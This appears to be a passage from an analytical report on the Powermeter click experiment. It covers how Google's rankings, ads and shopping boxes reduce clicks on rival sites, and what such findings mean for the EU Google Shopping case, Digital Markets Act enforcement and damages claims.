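| Agarwal and Sen | AI summary appears above the first result | −48% for that result | Searches with a summary at the top |

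The Expedia effect, 0.19 points, is far smaller than Powermeter's loss of 19 points, partly because each hotel got few clicks to begin with. An Expedia search showed about 27 hotels, each with roughly a 4% chance of a click, so 0.19 points is about a twentieth of a typical hotel's clicks. The effect is also an average over the whole list, whereas Powermeter tested only the top three places, where most of the clicks are. And hotel shoppers may look further down a list than someone who wants a quick answer from Google.

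The ad estimate differs from Powermeter's for other reasons. The ads came from four large retailers whose names many people knew, and some appeared in a column beside the results, where users' attention followed a different pattern. An ad that moved down one place also did not always end up below a similar link. The third ad in that column, for instance, was level with the first generic result and attracted more attention than expected for its rank.

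Relative losses are easier to compare than percentage points but, like them, may not hold from one kind of page to another. Applying Powermeter's 44% loss to a hotel site or a column of ads assumes that people read those pages the way they read Google's results.

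## What the findings mean for antitrust cases about self-preferencing

The European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in June 2017, six years before the Powermeter experiment began. The General Court largely upheld the decision on 10 November 2021, and the Court of Justice confirmed that ruling on 10 September 2024. *The End of the Google Shopping Saga* (Heimann, 2024) traces this history. The experiment came too late to serve as evidence in the case, but both sides relied on their own click experiments, so the case still shows what such evidence could have added.

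### The Commission's evidence on clicks and traffic

The Commission cited observed click rates and Microsoft's experiment on Bing as evidence that position affects clicks. Microsoft swapped the most relevant results near the top of the page with less relevant ones. The Commission's figure that a result loses about half its clicks when it moves from first to third place appears to come from this test. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues cite recital 460 of the decision for a similar loss among UK users, and the General Court (2021) places the Bing test in the same passage. The Powermeter experiment measured a 63% loss of clicks for the same demotion on Google.

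Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say that Microsoft stopped the test after a week because users were sensitive to the worse results. But the paragraph of the judgment they cite summarizes Google's arguments, not the court's findings. Google used the episode to argue that people notice relevance and don't simply click whatever is on top. Even if Google was right about why the test ended, people can notice that a page has got worse and still click less on the result that moved down.

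The Commission also had to show that Google's conduct had changed the traffic to rival services. It reported sudden drops of 85% in the United Kingdom, 92% in Germany and 80% in France for certain rival websites after demotions. The General Court's judgment describes several other kinds of evidence:

- **Statements from rivals.** eBay's comparison shopping subsidiaries lost about 30% of their traffic from Google's results in the UK between September 2009 and September 2010, 40% in France and 55% in Germany.
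- **Visibility and traffic.** The Sistrix Visibility Index tracks how often a website appears in Google's results and how high it ranks. For most of the rivals that the Commission charted, the index and the traffic from Google fell together. The German site idealo.de was an exception, and Google explained that it had never applied its Panda algorithm to that site.
- **Total traffic.** Google had identified 361 rival services. In the UK, their combined traffic from its results fell from more than 30 million clicks a month in September 2010 to fewer than 5 million by the end of 2016. Google's own service went from nothing in early 2008 to about 350 million. In Italy and the Netherlands, rivals' traffic stayed roughly stable overall.

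These figures describe what happened to real comparison shopping services, which Powermeter's data don't cover. But they combine the effects of demotion and boxes with those of anything else that changed over the same years. Powermeter avoids this problem, but it can't confirm a drop of 80% or 92%, because it never moved a result below third place, while even the highest-ranked rivals ended up on page four on average. Its results do make such drops easier to believe, since moving the first result down one place cut its clicks by 44%.

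### Google's own experiments

Google didn't deny that rivals had lost traffic, but it blamed the algorithms that had lowered their ranking. The Commission accepted that those algorithms were lawful in themselves. Google ran what it called an ablation experiment to show that its Shopping Units had done little damage. These were boxes of product ads, introduced under that name in 2013. One group of users saw no Shopping Units, and a control group saw the normal page. According to Google, the difference in clicks to rivals was a small percentage of those rivals' total traffic. Microsoft had removed similar boxes from Bing for some users in 2011, at the Commission's request, and Google described the effect there as trivial.

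Google also compared countries. Traffic to the comparison service Twenga, for example, followed broadly similar trends in France, where Google had introduced the boxes, and in Belgium, where it had not.

The General Court found all these comparisons insufficient because the demotion algorithms ran in both groups of users and in both countries, so their effect cancelled out. The case concerned demotion and promotion together, so the court considered the only proper comparison to be with a situation in which Google did neither.

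Powermeter's results suggest why the ablation experiment could find so small an effect. Adding a box reduced clicks on the first generic result by roughly a fifth, though with a wide margin of error. A rival on page four has hardly any clicks left to lose. If Google tests the boxes only after demoting its rivals, it will therefore measure almost no harm from the boxes.

The Commission tried to correct for this by recalculating Google's figures. In one calculation it assumed that rivals always appeared among the top four generic results, and in another it considered only product searches. Google replied that nothing justified the assumption, and that rivals also received many visitors from product searches that triggered no Shopping Unit. The General Court didn't need to rely on either calculation, since the Commission had made them only to answer Google's analysis.

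Powermeter's combined estimate for demotion, ads and boxes comes closer to what the court described. However, the "original order" in the experiment is whatever Google's algorithms produce today, including any demotions. A browser extension can't put a comparison service back where it would have ranked without Google's Panda algorithm. Google could run an experiment that does this, and an authority with access to Google's systems could ask for it.

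### What the courts required as proof

EU law prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. The General Court held that the Commission had to show at least potential anticompetitive effects. The Commission did not have to prove that rivals had left the market, or that prices had risen and innovation had slowed.

The Commission also did not have to construct a counterfactual, an account of how the market would have developed without the conduct. The court said that doing so could be arbitrary or even impossible if no similar market was free of the practices. The Commission could instead show that the practices and the changes in the market were correlated, and support the causal link with other information, such as statements from the businesses involved. Google could offer a counterfactual in reply, but the counterfactual had to cover all of the conduct.

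Google also lost an argument on appeal about the efficiency of its rivals. According to Clifford Chance's *EU Court of Justice Judgment in the Google Shopping Case* (2024), the Court of Justice thought their efficiency could not be tested reliably because Google's conduct had already distorted the market. A comparison service needs traffic to compete, and rivals could not replace the visits they lost with traffic from other sources.

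Under this standard, a better estimate of the position effect would probably not have changed the finding of abuse. Google did not dispute that a website's visibility in its results affects its traffic. An experiment could have helped more with Google's claim that comparison services lost traffic because they had not improved, while merchant platforms such as Amazon had, and users had come to prefer those platforms. The General Court rejected this explanation because Google could not separate the effect of the platforms' improvement from the effect of changes to its own algorithms. Either side could have used random swaps to estimate how much of the lost traffic was due to ranking.

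The court annulled the finding that Google had also harmed competition in general search, because the Commission had claimed potential effects there without analysing how much revenue was at stake or how it affected Google's competitors. An authority therefore still needs some concrete evidence for each market, even if it doesn't need a precise estimate.

### From lost clicks to lost visitors

A comparison shopping service also gets visitors who type in its address or arrive through ads and newsletters. To estimate how much of a rival's total traffic Google can redirect, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues multiply the loss of clicks by the share of visits exposed to it. They present the calculation as a thought experiment:

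| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of visits that come from Google | 0.8 | Assumed, with support from the Commission's decision |
| Share of those visits that arrive while the site ranks first or second | 0.7 | Assumed |
| Allowance for a smaller effect in second place | 0.8 | Assumed |
| Distortion for the first result, with ads, a box and a one-place demotion | 0.66 | Measured by Powermeter |

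On these assumptions, Google could redirect about 30% of all visits to the site (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 0.30).

The first input needs the most caution. To support it, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues cite the Commission's decision for the claim that up to 82% of visits to comparison services came through Google in 2022. The year must be wrong, because the decision dates from 2017. The General Court describes the underlying table as covering 13 services over six years from 2011. The earlier survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner dates the figure to 2012, which falls within that period.

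The 82% is also close to the top of the range. The share of visits that came from Google's generic results ranged from a little over 20% to more than 80%, depending on the service. Google told the court that the services got around half of their traffic elsewhere. The calculation therefore describes a service that depends unusually heavily on Google.

The distortion of 0.66 is too high for this case because it includes the effect of ordinary ads, which the Commission did not object to. The figure for a box and a demotion without ads, 0.53, is closer to the conduct. Demotion alone gives 0.44. The following table recalculates the loss with each figure, for a service that gets 80% of its visits from Google and for one that gets 50%:

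| Change to the page | Distortion (β) | Visits lost, 80% from Google | Visits lost, 50% from Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads, box and one-place demotion | 0.66 | 30% | 18% |
| Box and one-place demotion | 0.53 | 24% | 15% |
| One-place demotion only | 0.44 | 20% | 12% |

The 24% is the most relevant figure for a service as dependent on Google as the one in the thought experiment, but it is imprecise. It comes from a gap of about 15 points, with a standard error of around 4.5 points, so even allowing only for chance, the true figure could be anywhere from about 10% to nearly 40%. It also assumes that every affected visit comes from a search with a shopping box, an assumption Google attacked in the Commission's calculation. If boxes appeared on only half of these searches and the rest involved demotion alone, the loss would be about 22%.

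Other simplifications make the estimate too low. The calculation treats visits from third place and below as unaffected. It also applies the allowance for second place to first-place visits. That allowance is larger than the measurements justify, since the distortion measured in second place (0.39) was only about a tenth smaller than in first. Google also moved its rivals down much further than one place.

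Multiplying the inputs also assumes that visits from other sources stay the same when visits from Google fall. The comparison service Kelkoo told the General Court that losing search traffic later reduced its direct visits too, because people who visited directly had often discovered the site through Google's results.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues suggest turning the 30% into a conservative lower bound on performative power. The bound is conservative about the size of the demotion but not about dependence on Google. To call the result a bound for a particular service, an authority would have to replace the assumed inputs with that service's traffic records and past rankings.

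### Power, abuse and harm

A search engine can have a large position effect without being dominant. Powermeter measured at least as large a distortion on Bing as on Google, although from few searches. Yet the General Court dismissed Google's comparison with Bing's product ads partly because Microsoft's search engine was not dominant. If a website got 2% of its visits from Bing and the other inputs stayed the same, it would lose less than 1% of its traffic from a one-place demotion there. The share of a website's visits that comes through a search engine therefore matters as much as the engine's influence over each click.

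Every ranking puts some websites below others, so a search engine's power to steer clicks does not prove that it has abused that power. Powermeter would measure the same loss of clicks whether the search engine demoted a fraudulent shop or a competitor. In Google Shopping, the abuse was Google's unequal treatment of its own service and its rivals. An authority has to establish such treatment from the rules that the search engine applies.

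An authority assessing harm to competition also has to know whether rivals can replace the lost visits and stay in business. The Commission cited one statement that 21% of the 361 rivals were no longer active and another that 38% were. Powermeter did not follow any businesses, so it can't show how many would have survived with better placement.

Harm to consumers is harder still to infer from clicks. Google argued that its boxes served users because pictures and prices let people judge an offer before clicking on it. The General Court agreed that people clicked on the boxes primarily because they expected them to be useful, but found that the prominent position also contributed. It treated the benefit to users as a possible justification for the conduct, separate from the question of whether the conduct had effects. Powermeter recorded clicks on the boxes, but not whether people found a good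 offer there or missed a cheaper one on a rival site.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues acknowledge that fitting their approach into existing legal frameworks "is an open question". The two sides in a case can also dispute the choice of outcome and alternatives before anyone measures clicks.

### Later rules and damages claims

Newer European rules on self-preferencing require less proof of effects than the Google Shopping case did. The Digital Markets Act, an EU law, forbids the largest platforms to rank their own services more favourably than similar services from others. In July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €460 million for breaking this rule in search and gave it 60 days to comply (*Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The services concerned included shopping, hotels, transport and sports results.

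According to PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*, the Commission stated in its decision that it has no duty to investigate effects or harm, such as lost traffic, even when it assesses how serious a breach is. It judges favourable treatment by relative prominence, which includes how often a service appears, whether it has pictures and what users can do with it on the page. The Commission therefore does not need a click experiment to prove a breach.

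An experiment like Powermeter could be more useful for checking whether Google's changes work. Google may either give rivals the same prominence as its own services or remove that prominence from its own services, and the law requires it to show that its measures are effective. Two services might look equally prominent on the page and still attract very different numbers of clicks. Google has started testing new designs for shopping, hotel and flight results. If it randomly assigned users to the old or new design, the Commission could see whether rivals gained visits from the change.

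The UK's Competition and Markets Authority has its own fair ranking requirement for Google, from 2026. Under that requirement too, an experiment could estimate how many visits a website loses because of a disputed ranking change, but it could not determine whether Google had a fair reason for the change.

The size of the effect matters more in damages claims, because a court has to estimate what a business would have earned without the abuse. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Judgment (Preliminary Issue)* (2025) concerns UK claims that follow from the Commission's 2017 decision. PPC Land reports that a Stockholm court awarded damages to Klarna in July 2026 for harm to comparison shopping.

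A court could not simply apply Powermeter's 44% to a damages claim. It would need to know where the claimant ranked in each year, how far it fell and how much it earned per visitor. A count of visits might understate the loss, since Kelkoo and Twenga told the General Court that their remaining visitors had become less likely to buy. An experiment designed for such a claim would use product searches and include demotions to page two and beyond, but applying its results would still mean assuming that people respond to rankings today as they did a decade ago.

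The parties may also disagree about when the abuse ended. Law360's *Google Says Shopping Search Remedy Ended Antitrust Abuse* reports that Google denied before a tribunal that it had continued to disadvantage rivals after the 2017 decision. An experiment on the current page could test whether rivals' offers attract as many clicks as Google's when the two swap places, but it couldn't measure how earlier versions of the page affected rivals.
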